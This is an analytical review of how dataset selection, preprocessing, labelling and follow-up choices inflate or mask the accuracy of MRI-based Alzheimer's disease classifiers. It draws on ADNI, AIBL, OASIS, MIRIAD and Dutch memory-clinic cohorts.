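Small differences in the table could be due to chance. The 1,980 scans come from only 360 people, so each test set had about 24 patients and 30 controls, and sensitivity varied between runs with a standard deviation of 7 to 10 points. The equal scores of 81.6% are good evidence that a network does not need the contrast between grey and white matter, but weaker evidence that the network trained on full-brightness scans did not use it, because a network may use information it does not need.

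### How the heat maps work

Tinauer and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to find out which parts of the image the networks used. This method starts with the network's score for one person and works backwards through the layers, dividing the score among the values that produced it. Each voxel ends up with a share of the score, called its relevance, and these shares form a heat map of the brain.

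Each step follows the same rule. A value in one layer is a weighted sum of values in the layer before, and its relevance passes back to them in proportion to what each contributed. In the variant used here, only positive contributions count:

R_i = Σ_j (c_ij / Σ_k c_kj) × R_j

R_j is the relevance of value j in the later layer. c_ij is the contribution of value i in the earlier layer to value j, or zero if that contribution is negative. If a value with a relevance of 0.9 received contributions of 2, 1 and −1, the three inputs would get relevances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The map therefore shows only what raised the score.

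Tinauer and colleagues averaged the relevance maps for each version and displayed the voxels that made up the top 40% of relevance. For skull-stripped scans, these voxels lay mostly along the edge of the brain. In the maps for black-and-white images, the ventricles also appeared from the middle threshold up, and the hippocampi appeared at the highest threshold.

The maps of the stripped black-and-white scans also resembled those of the stripped full-brightness scans, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.58, compared with 0.08 to 0.23 for the versions that kept the skull. Part of this resemblance comes from the method, because voxels with a value of zero get no relevance under the rule above, so all maps of stripped scans are blank outside the brain and agree there. The overlap between the most relevant areas is a better measure because it ignores the blank background. For the top 10% of relevance,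 it was 15–17% among stripped versions and about 1% or less between stripped and whole-head versions. The stripped versions therefore shared some features, but most of their highlighted areas differed.

### Is the outline of the brain an artefact?

Tinauer and colleagues conclude that skull-stripping induces shortcut learning. They compare it to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around it. They argue that stripping adds an artificial contour to the image and that the network relies on this contour instead of finer changes in the tissue.

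The results support the claim that the networks used the outline drawn by the skull-stripping software, which evidently contained much of the information they needed. At the lowest threshold, nearly everything inside the stripped brain is white, so the image is close to a silhouette, yet accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 62.5% at the same threshold with the skull in place.

But the outline also reflects real tissue loss, because a correctly drawn outline of a shrunken brain differs from that of a healthy one. Warping the brains to a template reduces this difference but, as Tinauer and colleagues note, does not fully correct for atrophy. They describe volumetry, the measurement of brain volumes, as a well-established feature, although they call its introduction artificial. A network that measures shrinkage from the outline is using a sign of the disease, though a nonspecific one.

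One of their results suggests that much of the useful shape information was present before skull-stripping. Whole-head scans at the highest threshold reached 78.0% without an outline from stripping software. At that threshold, the dark fluid around the brain and in the ventricles turns black, so the edges of the tissue stand out. Thresholding gained 6.8 points, compared with 10.5 for skull-stripping. The shapes the network used in these images came from the scan itself, although the warping could still have altered them.

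Skull stripping may also help by removing irrelevant information. *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* reports that stripping raised the accuracy of an MRI classifier from 78.2% to 82.0%, and attributes the gain to removing noise and irrelevant features. A small network with few training scans would benefit most from this. Tinauer and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned their network for stripped scans, which may have put the whole-head versions at a disadvantage.

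Heat maps can't distinguish cortical shrinkage from skull-stripping errors, because either could cause them to highlight the edge of the brain. The disease might even cause these errors indirectly, if the software makes more of them on shrunken brains. A classifier that relied on them would still be using a shortcut, because it would fail once a hospital used different stripping software.

Testing on a second dataset can help show whether image preparation adds a false clue or removes one. In *A Hybrid Approach for Brain-Tumor Detection and Classification from MRI Images*, skull-stripping and cropping lowered the average accuracy of 28 networks from 99.1% to 98.0% on the original dataset but raised it from 89.5% to 93.8% on another. This suggests that the networks had partly relied on the skull, the background or the image borders. If skull-stripping added a false clue to Alzheimer's scans,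 accuracy should instead rise on the original dataset and fall on scans prepared with other software.

A more direct experiment would train one network on the software's original brain silhouettes and another on the same silhouettes after correction by hand. Experts who don't know the diagnoses would make the corrections, using one scan from each of the 360 people. Both networks should do about equally well on new people if the signal is real tissue loss, but the network trained on corrected silhouettes should do much worse if the signal comes from the software's errors. A third network could receive only the voxels where the software and the experts disagree. If it predicted the diagnosis better than chance, the errors would contain information about the diagnosis, and the gap between the first two networks would show how much of the accuracy depends on them.

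## Who is recruited and how the diagnosis is assigned

Even when patients and controls match on age, sex, scanner and image quality, they may not resemble the people a doctor sees. Researchers mostly recruit people whose diagnosis is clear, which makes the groups easier to tell apart. They also take their labels from clinical judgements, some of which are wrong.

### Clear cases and healthy volunteers

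ADNI set out to study people like those who join drug trials, as Aisen, Donohue and colleagues explain in *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Clinical Core* (2024). Its entry criteria use three tests. The Mini–Mental State Examination (MMSE) measures general cognition on a 30-point scale. The Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) is 0 for no dementia, 0.5 for very mild problems and 1 for mild dementia. The third test counts how many of 25 details from a short story a person remembers after a delay. The table shows the entry limits in ADNI's first phase. The recall limits shown are for people with 16 years of education.

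| | CN | MCI | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMSE | 24–30 | 24–30 | 20–26 |
| CDR | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 or 1 |
| Story recall | 9 or more | 8 or less | 8 or less |

Controls also had to be free of memory complaints. Someone with a complaint and a recall score of 10 therefore didn't qualify for any group, although a memory clinic would see many such people. ADNI began admitting them in 2010 as "early MCI".

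Most people with a second brain disease cannot join either. *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative‐4 (ADNI‐4) Engagement Core* (Rivera Mindt, Arentoft and colleagues, 2024) lists the exclusions for the newest phase, which enrolled its first participant in July 2023. The exclusions include Parkinson's disease, vascular dementia, brain tumours, seizure disorders, large strokes and a major depressive episode within the past year. Doctors at a memory clinic have to tell these conditions apart from AD.

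Leaving people with other dementias out of a study can raise a classifier's specificity considerably. Suppose a network that responds to tissue loss labels 85% of people with AD and 15% of healthy volunteers as having AD. Other dementias also shrink the brain, so it might give the same label to 60% of people with those conditions. Its specificity would be 85% among healthy people and 40% among people with other dementias. In a clinic where the people without AD are split equally between these two groups, its overall specificity would be 62.5%. This change in accuracy due to the mix of people tested is called a spectrum effect. Sensitivity can also fall if the clinic's patients have milder disease than those in the study.

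In *Predicting the progression of mild cognitive impairment using machine learning*, Ansart, Epelbaum and colleagues (2021) argue that doctors need to know which neurological disorder a person is developing, and rarely need to separate future AD patients from people who will develop none. They knew of no widely available dataset for training a program to identify the disorder. Most studies use ADNI instead, including 67 of the 92 that Martin, Townend and colleagues (2023) reviewed in *Interpretable machine learning for dementia*.

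Memory clinics select their cohorts differently from ADNI. *Cross-Cohort Generalizability of Deep and Conventional Machine Learning for MRI-based Diagnosis* (Bron, Klein and colleagues, 2020) used a Dutch memory clinic cohort that had no fixed limits on test scores and accepted all kinds of MCI, while ADNI requires a memory deficit. The Dutch comparison group consisted of patients who had come to the clinic with complaints but showed no measurable impairment.

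### Education and race in ADNI

ADNI participants average 16 years of education. Rivera Mindt and colleagues found that of 2,286 people from the earlier phases, about 87% were non-Latino White, 5% Black, 4% Latino and 2% Asian, and only 16% had 12 or fewer years of schooling. They also note that Black and Latino Americans are up to twice as likely as White Americans to develop AD. ADNI's share of White participants is typical. *Quantification of race/ethnicity representation in Alzheimer's disease neuroimaging research in the USA* gives a median of 88.9% across 719 studies.

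The medical exclusions partly explain why some groups are underrepresented, because people from those groups more often have other illnesses. The newest phase accepts people with more vascular disease, no longer requires a lumbar puncture, tests people in Spanish at some sites and pays the relatives or friends who accompany participants. Its goal is for at least half of new participants to belong to an ethnic minority, have 12 or fewer years of education or live in a rural area.

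By April 2024, 21 of the first 35 new participants (60%) met that description. Nearly all of the change was in ethnicity. Eighteen belonged to a minority, but only five (14%) had 12 or fewer years of education, about the same share as before, and none lived in a rural area. ADNI also expects 500 to 750 earlier participants to continue, so the whole cohort will change more slowly.

More varied recruitment can create a new imbalance. Eight of the 12 new controls belonged to an ethnic minority, compared with three of the nine people with dementia. With so few people, this could be chance, but if the difference persists, a classifier trained on the newest data could use race as a shortcut for predicting diagnosis.

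### Prevalence and predictive value

Researchers also decide how many patients and how many controls to recruit. This does not affect sensitivity or specificity, but it does affect how often a positive result is right. That proportion is the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of the people tested who have the disease. Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 85% tests 1,000 people. If 500 of them have AD, it correctly identifies 425 and wrongly labels 75 of the other 500 as having AD, so 85% of its positive results are correct. This share is its positive predictive value (PPV). If only 100 have AD, it correctly identifies 85 but wrongly labels 135 of the other 900, and the PPV falls to 39%.

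Negative results are more reliable at the lower prevalence. Of the 780 people who test negative, 765 (98%) do not have AD, compared with 85% when half of the people tested have it. The classifier may therefore be good at ruling out AD in a general practice but poor at confirming it.

A spectrum effect worsens the problem. With the earlier example's specificity of 62.5% and a prevalence of 10%, the positive predictive value (PPV) is 20%.

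The proportion of people with MCI who progress to dementia varies greatly even within ADNI. In *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Bondade (2026) found that 50.6% progressed within four years in the first phase, but only 17.8% in later phases. A classifier with 80% sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of 80% in the first phase and 46% in the later ones.

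### Clinical diagnoses checked by autopsy

Beach, Monsell and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy of the Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer Disease*, compared diagnoses made at American Alzheimer's centres with the autopsies of 919 people who had had dementia. Sensitivity was 71–87% and specificity 44–71%, depending on whether "possible" AD counted as a diagnosis or only "probable" AD, and on how much brain damage counted as AD at autopsy. Of the people diagnosed with a different dementia, 39% had enough AD pathology to meet the minimum threshold. *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, a set of slides on the same study, gives a median sensitivity of 87% and a median specificity of 58% for 25 earlier studies.

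Tinauer and colleagues cite the range from the 919 autopsies to show that AD is difficult to diagnose. Everyone in the autopsy study had dementia, so the doctors had to distinguish AD from diseases that resemble it. Most networks only have to distinguish people with AD from healthy people, so a specificity of 90% does not show that a network outperforms doctors.

Doctors also diagnose more accurately when the alternatives are easier to rule out. *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis in neurodegenerative diseases* covers 455 German autopsies and reports a specificity of at least 89.5% for each of nine diseases, but the cases included Huntington's disease and motor neuron disease, which doctors seldom confuse with AD. *Neuropathological diagnoses and clinical correlates in older adults in Brazil* reports a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 47% for clinical diagnosis of AD among 287 people with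 dementia, many of whom had vascular disease.

Part of the diagnostic error comes from mixed disease. *On gaps of clinical diagnosis of dementia subtypes* compares diagnoses with autopsies at each stage of dementia, and treats AD alone and AD combined with Lewy body disease as separate categories. A diagnosis of AD alone therefore counts as wrong for someone who had both diseases. The table also shows results recalculated from the paper's counts, with any diagnosis that includes AD counted as correct for anyone who had AD.

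| Stage | AD at autopsy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDR 0.5 | Alone | 57% | 56% |
| CDR 0.5 | With or without Lewy body disease | 61% | 69% |
| CDR 1 | Alone | 86% | 37% |
| CDR 1 | With or without Lewy body disease | 88% | 59% |

The more generous count raises specificity by 13 points at the earlier stage and 22 at the later one, but many errors remain. ADNI recruits its patients from these same two stages. Doctors often miss Lewy body disease elsewhere too. In *Towards optimizing the diagnosis of Lewy body dementia*, 1,020 people had Lewy bodies throughout the cortex at autopsy, and doctors had diagnosed 483 of them (47%) with AD but not Lewy body dementia.

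A network that reproduces clinical labels perfectly also reproduces their errors. Suppose 60 of 100 people with dementia have AD, and doctors diagnose it with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. They are right about 48 of the 60 and 24 of the other 40, or 72 people in total. A network that always agrees with them would also be right about 72 people, but its reported accuracy would be 100% because it is scored against their diagnoses. A network that recognised the disease perfectly would have a reported accuracy of only 72%.

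Random diagnostic errors may average out in training, so a network could learn the typical pattern of AD and be right more often than its labels. Researchers who tested it against the same kind of labels would count its correct answers as errors wherever the labels were wrong. Systematic errors, such as diagnosing most Lewy body disease as AD, do not average out.

### Labels based on amyloid and tau

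Amyloid and tau are the proteins that build up in the brain in AD. PET scans can detect both in living people, using radioactive tracers that bind to them. Aisen and colleagues report that when ADNI added amyloid scans, about 25% of its participants with mild dementia and 45% of those with MCI did not have raised amyloid, while more than a third of the controls did.

These figures limit how well any amyloid detector could match ADNI's clinical labels. A perfect detector would label 75% of the people with dementia and more than a third of the controls as patients, so its balanced accuracy would be at most 71%. Wen and colleagues' networks reached 76–89% when separating AD from CN. If the proportions were similar in their sample, the networks must have used something other than amyloid, such as the tissue loss that accompanies symptoms whatever their cause.

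Amyloid status is the better label for a classifier meant to detect the disease process, and a clinical diagnosis is better for one meant to detect dementia. Amyloid status is harder to predict, because a T1-weighted scan doesn't show amyloid directly. ADNI began scanning for tau more recently, which limits how many participants have a tau label.

Some teams combine the two kinds of label. *Prediction of amyloid pathology in cognitively unimpaired individuals using voxel-wise analysis* sorts ADNI participants into 79 unimpaired people without amyloid, 50 unimpaired people with it, and 274 people with amyloid and either MCI or AD. A classifier that compared only the first and last groups would have more reliable labels. But this comparison leaves out unimpaired people with amyloid and patients without it. These people are probably the hardest to classify, and a clinic would have to assess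 them too.

### When the inputs helped to set the label

A result is circular if the classifier receives information used to assign the label. In the review by Martin and colleagues, the highest accuracy for AD against controls was 96.8%, from a model by Qiu and colleagues that used MMSE score, age and sex as well as the scan. ADNI's first phase admitted no one with dementia whose MMSE score was above 26, so labelling everyone who scored 26 or less as a patient would identify every patient and misclassify only the controls who scored 24 to 26. A program that received the story recall score and years of education could separate the first phase's controls from everyone else without error.

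Scans can also help set the label. In *An MRI-Derived Definition of MCI-to-AD Conversion for Long-Term, Automatic Prognosis*, Aksu (2011) counted a person with MCI as a converter if a classifier trained on AD and control scans labelled any of that person's follow-up scans as AD. A second classifier predicted this outcome much more accurately than it predicted progression on the CDR. Aksu argued for this definition because ADNI has no definitive examples of conversion, and because the resulting groups differed more consistently in brain regions known to be affected by AD. But both classifiers use scans of the same people, so any feature that stays the same between visits, such as an unusually small hippocampus or the scanner, makes the second classifier look better at forecasting than it is. Hospital labels carry a similar risk if the doctor looked at the scan before making the diagnosis.

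Removing one test from the inputs is a weak check for circularity. Bondade predicted progression from cognitive tests and brain volumes, and leaving out the CDR lowered the AUC only from 0.859 to 0.849. But the model still received the MMSE and a questionnaire about everyday functioning, so it used much of the same information as the doctors who make the diagnosis.

### Three or five years of follow-up for MCI

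The follow-up period affects both who counts as pMCI or sMCI and who stays in the sample. Bron and colleagues used three years. Petersen and colleagues used five, and counted someone as stable only if ADNI had recorded a valid diagnosis between years three and five.

| | Three years, Bron and colleagues | Five years, Petersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| pMCI | 231 | 254 |
| sMCI | 628 | 260 |
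| Share with pMCI | 27% | 49% |
| Accuracy of labelling everyone sMCI | 73% | 51% |
| PPV with 75% sensitivity and specificity | 52% | 75% |

The difference comes mainly from the loss of stable participants and little from the longer period, since the number of people with pMCI is almost the same. Someone who progressed after one year and then left ADNI would count as pMCI under the five-year definition, but someone who was stable for two years and then left would not count at all. This raises the share of people with pMCI above the true rate of progression.

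The three-year definition seems to have the opposite problem. Bron and colleagues included 859 of the 878 people with MCI enrolled in the ADNI phases they used. Between 5% and 10% of ADNI participants leave each year, or 14–27% over three years. Many of the 628 people labelled stable must have left before the three years were over, and some of them probably developed dementia later.

Requiring long follow-up can remove a large part of the sample. *Machine Learning for Diagnosis of AD and Prediction of MCI Progression* starts with 284 people who progressed and 260 who did not, then drops 132 of the stable people because ADNI had followed them for less than four years. This exclusion alone would raise the share of progressors from 52% to 69%. In *A Role for Prior Knowledge in Statistical Classification of the Transition* (2020), 308 people from ADNI's first phase had enough data at 24 months,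 but only 265 did at 36 months.

Other rules exclude the people who decline fastest. *Sensitivity comparison of longitudinal cognitive function indicators of Alzheimer's disease* requires at least three follow-up visits before an AD diagnosis, so its 184 progressors include no one diagnosed at the first or second visit.

Ansart and colleagues found that most methods that predict less than three years ahead are no more accurate than calling everyone stable. In ADNI, calling everyone stable is correct for 71.6% of people with MCI after two years. The two best classifiers of Bron and colleagues were correct for 69.5% and 65.8% of people, less than the 73% in the table. Their AUCs of 0.756 and 0.742 show that they still had some predictive value, which can't be seen from their accuracy alone.

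Ansart and colleagues found that 22.6% of the 234 experiments they reviewed set no time limit for the diagnosis being predicted. They describe a 2018 study by Ding and colleagues, which Fox News presented as evidence that AI could predict Alzheimer's six years before doctors. That study labeled each person with their final diagnosis, however long the follow-up had lasted, so a stable person who left after two years could count as a correct six-year prediction.

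Unequal follow-up can also reveal the diagnosis to a program that uses data from several visits. Bondade's model had an AUC of 0.934 when it used everything ADNI had recorded, and 0.833 when follow-up was limited to four years for both groups. Further corrections raised it to 0.859. With limits between two and five years, the AUC stayed between 0.813 and 0.854, so making follow-up equal seems to matter more than the exact limit.

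Even the corrected figure is probably too high. Bondade used only visits before a dementia diagnosis, so a person diagnosed after one year contributed one year of visits, while a stable person contributed up to four. The number of visits was itself an input, but a doctor making a prediction can't know how many visits a patient will have before a future diagnosis. The most important input, which measures how irregularly a person's results are spread across visits, can also reach higher values when there are more visits.

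The mix of early and late MCI has a large effect of its own. ADNI classes people as late MCI if their story recall is about 1.5 standard deviations below the norm, and as early MCI if it is about one standard deviation below. In Bondade's sample, 211 of the 240 people who progressed had late MCI at the start, compared with 251 of the 501 who did not. Predicting that everyone with late MCI will progress, and that everyone with early MCI will not, has a sensitivity of 87.9%, a specificity of 49.9% and a balanced accuracy of 69%. The CNNs of Wen and colleagues scored 69–74% on a different ADNI sample, so a label based largely on one memory test does almost as well as a network that uses a scan of the whole brain.

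Survival analysis does not require labelling people who leave a study as stable or progressive. It uses their data up to the last visit and treats their later outcome as unknown. *Longitudinal Boundary Sharpness Coefficient Slopes Predict Time to Alzheimer's Disease Conversion* (2026) applies it to 95 people who progressed and 355 who had not by their last scan, an average of 5.6 years after the first. The method assumes that people who leave have the same later risk as similar people who stay. The paper describes this as plausible because ADNI follows a fixed schedule of visits. But people may leave because their memory is getting worse, in which case the analysis would underestimate the risk of dementia.

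## Tests on other cohorts and memory clinics

A classifier that relies on a peculiarity of its training cohort should do worse on people from elsewhere. How much a test reveals depends on how the training and test data differ. The table lists five kinds of test, from least to most strict.

| Test | Problems it can expose | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random split by person | Memorised brains | Any imbalance in the dataset, since both parts share it |
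| Held-out sites | Clues tied to one hospital or scanner | Imbalances found at all sites, such as the link between field strength and diagnosis in ADNI |
| Another research cohort | Imbalances that the second cohort lacks | The choice of clear cases and healthy volunteers, if both cohorts made it |
| Routine clinic patients | Trouble with other brain diseases, mild cases, contrast agent and poor images | Clues from medical routine, such as which patients get which scan |
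| Prospective use | Selection of patients whose diagnosis is already known, changes in equipment over time | Differences at hospitals outside the trial |

Testing a classifier on a second cohort is stricter than testing it on new people from the first, but the classifier can still score higher on the second cohort if that cohort has only obvious cases.

### Holding out whole sites

Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A practical Alzheimer’s disease classifier via brain imaging-based deep learning*, tested a CNN on scans from ADNI sites left out of its AD training. They used 6,857 scans of 380 people with AD and 698 controls, divided the sites into five groups, and tested on each group once. Accuracy was 90.9% overall and ranged from 86.7% to 94.4% across the groups.

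If one ADNI site had enrolled mostly patients, a network trained on a random split by person could learn to recognise that site's scanner and label everyone scanned there as a patient. It could not learn this if all of the site's scans were in the test set. Holding out a site does not stop a network from using field strength, however, because ADNI changed from 1.5 T to 3 T throughout the cohort. A network that associates 1.5 T with AD can apply the same rule at a site that was not in its training data.

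Lu and colleagues also compared accuracy at the two field strengths and found 91.1% at 1.5 T and 91.4% at 3 T, which they take as further support for the classifier's robustness. But equal accuracy does not rule out a shortcut, because a shortcut based on field strength moves sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions. With equal numbers of patients and controls, a network with 96% sensitivity and 86% specificity at 1.5 T, and the reverse at 3 T, would have an accuracy of 91% at both.

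Lu and colleagues also first trained a larger network to recognise a person's sex, using a pool of 85,721 scans from 34 datasets, and then reused its early layers for the AD classifier. The 34 datasets include ADNI and OASIS, two of the four collections on which they later tested the classifier. ADNI always stayed in the training data for the sex task, so the early layers had already adapted to scans from the "unseen" sites.

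This overlap is probably much less harmful than ordinary leakage. The first-stage labels were male and female, so the network could not memorise who had AD. It could still have adapted to the look of ADNI and OASIS scans, which it could not do for scans from a new hospital. The other two test cohorts, AIBL and a small London cohort called MIRIAD, do not have this problem because neither is among the 34 datasets.

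### The same cohort can be hard or easy

Wen and colleagues trained their networks on ADNI and tested them on 200 other ADNI participants, on AIBL and on OASIS. They chose AIBL for its similarity to ADNI, and OASIS to see how the networks did on a different kind of cohort. The table gives the balanced accuracy for separating AD from CN, using the version of each design that did best on the validation data.

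| Classifier | ADNI, validation | ADNI, test | AIBL | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, whole brain | 85% | 85% | 86% | 68% |
| CNN, hippocampus | 88% | 89% | 84% | 69% |
| CNN, 36 patches | 83% | 86% | 80% | 71% |
| CNN, slices | 79% | 76% | 76% | 65% |
| CNN, slices with leakage | 100% | 75% | 80% | 68% |
| Support vector machine | 88% | 88% | 88% | 70% |

Results on AIBL were close to those on new ADNI participants, but the properly trained classifiers scored 11 to 20 points lower on OASIS. The simple support vector machine (SVM) generalized to these cohorts as well as any of the CNNs.

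Wen and colleagues write that the network trained with leakage did not generalise well, and its score fell from 100% in validation to 75% on new ADNI participants. Yet it did about as well on those participants as the slice network trained with a correct split, and slightly better on AIBL and OASIS. In this case the leakage inflated the validation score without noticeably harming performance on new people, and a test on new people from the same cohort was enough to reveal the inflation.

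Milder disease may account for most of the drop on OASIS, without any difference in scanner or image quality. Of the 100 people labelled AD in OASIS-1, 70 have only very mild dementia. Suppose a classifier has a specificity of 85% and detects 85% of patients with clearer dementia but only 50% of those with very mild dementia. With the OASIS-1 mix of patients, its sensitivity would be 60.5% and its balanced accuracy 73%.

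The OASIS results of Lu and colleagues fit this explanation. They counted OASIS participants as having AD only if their MMSE score was 22 or less and their CDR was at least 1. Controls needed an MMSE score above 26 and a CDR of 0. These limits are stricter than ADNI's and excluded many of the milder cases that ADNI would accept. The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 92% on this group, compared with 65–71% for the classifiers of Wen and colleagues in the table. The two teams also used different networks and different OASIS releases, which may explain part of the gap.

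| Test data | People with AD | Controls | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI, held-out sites | 380 | 698 | 83.8% | 94.2% | 0.963 |
| AIBL | 82 | 324 | 88.1% | 95.8% | 0.966 |
| MIRIAD | 46 | 23 | 89.7% | 100% | 0.994 |
| OASIS, clear cases | 34 | 213 | 93.2% | 90.8% | 0.976 |

The strongest results against the view that high accuracy on ADNI comes mainly from artefacts are the network's plain accuracies of 94.5% on AIBL, 93.6% on MIRIAD and 91.1% on OASIS. The AIBL figure is the most convincing because it comes from 406 people with doctors' diagnoses, none of whom were in the earlier training data. A network that depended heavily on the history of ADNI's scanners should have done worse on AIBL than at ADNI's own sites, but this one did slightly better. Its balanced accuracy on AIBL was 92%, four points higher than that of the SVM of Wen and colleagues.

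MIRIAD is useful because differences between scanners can't help a classifier tell its patients from its controls. One radiographer made all of its scans on a single 1.5 T machine, as Yu, Lopez Escoriza and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparative Study of Anatomical and Learned Features in AI Models*. The cohort is tiny, however. Lu and colleagues give a confidence interval of 100% to 100% for specificity, calculated by repeatedly drawing half of the scans. But the 235 control scans come from only 23 people, and 23 correct results out of 23 are compatible with a true specificity of about 85%.

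### Progression is harder to transfer

The AIBL results are much less reassuring for classifying pMCI against sMCI. Wen and colleagues' whole-brain networks scored 69–73% on ADNI but 50–52% on AIBL, which is chance level. The hippocampus networks fell from 74% to 57–60%, and the SVM from 75–76% to 60–68%. One version of the patch network scored 44%, which is below chance.

A field-strength shortcut could contribute to this pattern. In the sample of Petersen and colleagues, field strength was a stronger clue for this task than for AD against CN, so losing it should reduce performance more here. But chance is also a serious possibility. Wen and colleagues trained each network five times on overlapping parts of the ADNI data, and the five versions of one patch design scored from 52% to 74% on the same AIBL participants. Such a wide range suggests that the test group was small.

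Lu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.82 for predicting progression, compared with the roughly 0.75 they give for the best earlier methods. Their network labelled 65.2% of the pMCI scans and 20.4% of the sMCI scans as AD, a balanced accuracy of 72.4%. All the scans came from ADNI, so the result does not contradict the failure on AIBL. Lu and colleagues also set no common follow-up period, and counted people as stable if they had not progressed by the end of their time in the study.

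### Patients from Dutch memory clinics

Bron and colleagues tested ADNI-trained classifiers on data closer to clinical practice. The data came from a biobank that enrols visitors to specialist memory clinics and is run by eight Dutch university medical centres. They compared a CNN with an SVM and gave both a map of grey matter calculated from each scan. After cross-validation in ADNI, they retrained both classifiers on all of its AD and CN participants and applied them unchanged to the Dutch scans.

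| Task | Cohort | AUC, SVM | AUC, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD against controls | ADNI | 0.940 | 0.933 |
| AD against controls | Dutch clinics | 0.896 | 0.876 |
| Progression from MCI | ADNI | 0.756 | 0.742 |
| Progression from MCI | Dutch clinics | 0.665 | 0.702 |

Bron and colleagues call the loss minor, and for the diagnosis of AD it was 0.04 to 0.06. They suggest that differences in scan settings, country, admission criteria and the choice of controls may explain it. The Dutch controls all had memory complaints, which should make them harder to tell from patients than ADNI's controls, most of whom had none.

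But the Dutch controls were also much younger than the Dutch patients, averaging 63.2 years against 73.1, whereas the two ADNI groups averaged 74.2 and 74.9. If ages are normally distributed, age alone has an AUC of 0.76 in the Dutch sample and 0.53 in ADNI. Because age barely distinguishes the ADNI groups, the classifiers probably did not learn to use it there. The age gap could still improve their results in the Dutch sample, because younger brains look less like brains with AD. The true loss for people of the same age may therefore be larger than 0.04 to 0.06. Comparing only patients and controls of similar age would show whether it is.

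The gap could also hide a shortcut in other classifiers. If a team trained a network on a cohort with older patients and younger controls, and the network learned to estimate age, it would reach an AUC of about 0.76 on the Dutch data without recognising AD. The link between sex and AD, however, reverses between ADNI and the Dutch sample. Women made up 45% of the patients and 52% of the controls in ADNI, but 53% of the patients and 33% of the controls in the Dutch sample. A network that had learned ADNI's weak link between being male and having AD would lose accuracy on the Dutch data, which makes them a good test for a sex shortcut.

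Age can't help much in predicting progression, because the two Dutch MCI groups differed by only 1.6 years on average. The AUC fell by 0.09 for the SVM and 0.04 for the CNN. With 48 people who progressed and 91 who did not, the confidence intervals run from 0.58 to 0.76 for the SVM and from 0.62 to 0.79 for the CNN, so the data do not show which method transfers better. Bron and colleagues required only six months of follow-up in the Dutch cohort, so some of the 91 may have progressed later.

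The participants came from memory clinics but did not represent the full range of patients seen there. Bron and colleagues included people with memory complaints, MCI or dementia due to AD who had a high-resolution scan within 90 days of a consultation. That left 557 of the biobank's 1,026 participants. The test excluded people with other kinds of dementia, so it doesn't show how often the classifiers would mistake those diseases for AD.

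Less selected patients seem to be harder to classify. Yu and colleagues got much lower scores on OASIS-4, a dataset of 180 people with memory complaints, than on most research cohorts. Bottani and colleagues saw a similar drop with the Paris hospital scans.

### Foundation models

A foundation model is a large network that researchers first train on many scans without diagnostic labels and then adapt to particular tasks. Researchers hope that training on tens of thousands of brains will make the network depend less on the quirks of one cohort. To test this, Yu and colleagues pretrained vision transformers on 69,878 scans of 65,249 people, mainly from UK Biobank, and used no AD cohort in pretraining. They left out BrainIAC, an existing foundation model, because its pretraining data included several of the cohorts they wanted to test on.

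For their own best model, they added a stage that trained the network to outline 39 brain regions. They then adapted it with scans from 1,453 ADNI participants and tested it on 364 others and on seven outside cohorts. The model had to separate AD, MCI and CN, and its score is the average AUC over the pairs of groups. They repeated this with NACC, an American collection with many scanners and protocols, as the training cohort.

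| Test cohort | Trained on ADNI | Trained on NACC |
|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| NACC | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| AIBL | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| OASIS-1 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| OASIS-2 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| OASIS-3 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| OASIS-4 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| MIRIAD | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The same model, trained on ADNI, scored between 0.65 and 0.99 depending on the test cohort. It did better on five of the seven outside cohorts than on new ADNI participants. It would look nearly perfect if tested only on MIRIAD and poor if tested only on OASIS-4.

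The classification task differs between cohorts. MIRIAD has no MCI group, so its score comes only from the easiest comparison, AD against CN. OASIS-1 has many young controls, which makes age a strong clue, and Yu and colleagues list all 416 participants in their test data. A score of 0.81 or even 0.91 on OASIS-1 is therefore weak evidence that the network can recognise AD among older people.

Comparing networks trained on different cohorts but tested on the same one is more informative than comparing scores across test cohorts. On ADNI, the network trained on NACC scored 0.77 and the one trained on ADNI scored 0.78. On NACC, their scores differed by 0.03. These small gaps suggest that peculiarities of the training cohort added little to either network's score on that cohort. On OASIS-4, both networks scored 0.65. If reliance on clues specific to ADNI had caused the low score, training on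 NACC's more varied scans should have raised it. The patients in OASIS-4 are probably harder to classify, although imbalances common to both training cohorts could also contribute.

Pretraining made little difference. A logistic regression using 178 measurements of brain volume, surface area and thickness had an AUC of 0.63 on OASIS-4 and 0.97 on MIRIAD, close to the transformer's results. Across ADNI and the seven outside cohorts, the transformer's advantage over the regression and an ordinary CNN was statistically significant only on OASIS-2. Yu and colleagues conclude that performance may have plateaued with the public datasets now available. These findings also cast some doubt on whether Lu and colleagues' good results came from pretraining on a huge number of scans, though their technique, reusing a sex classifier, was different.

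Other foundation-model papers use the word "generalizable" for less demanding tests. *BrainDINO* (2026) reports the highest scores among the models it compares on OASIS, but it used 195 OASIS participants for training and another 40 from the same cohort for testing. With 40 test participants, an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 12 points. *A generalizable structural brain MRI foundation model via dual-priority federated pretraining* (2026) likewise adapts and tests its model on separate parts of a single ADNI dataset. Such tests can show that pretraining reduces the number of labelled scans a network needs, but not whether the finished classifier works in other cohorts or clinics.

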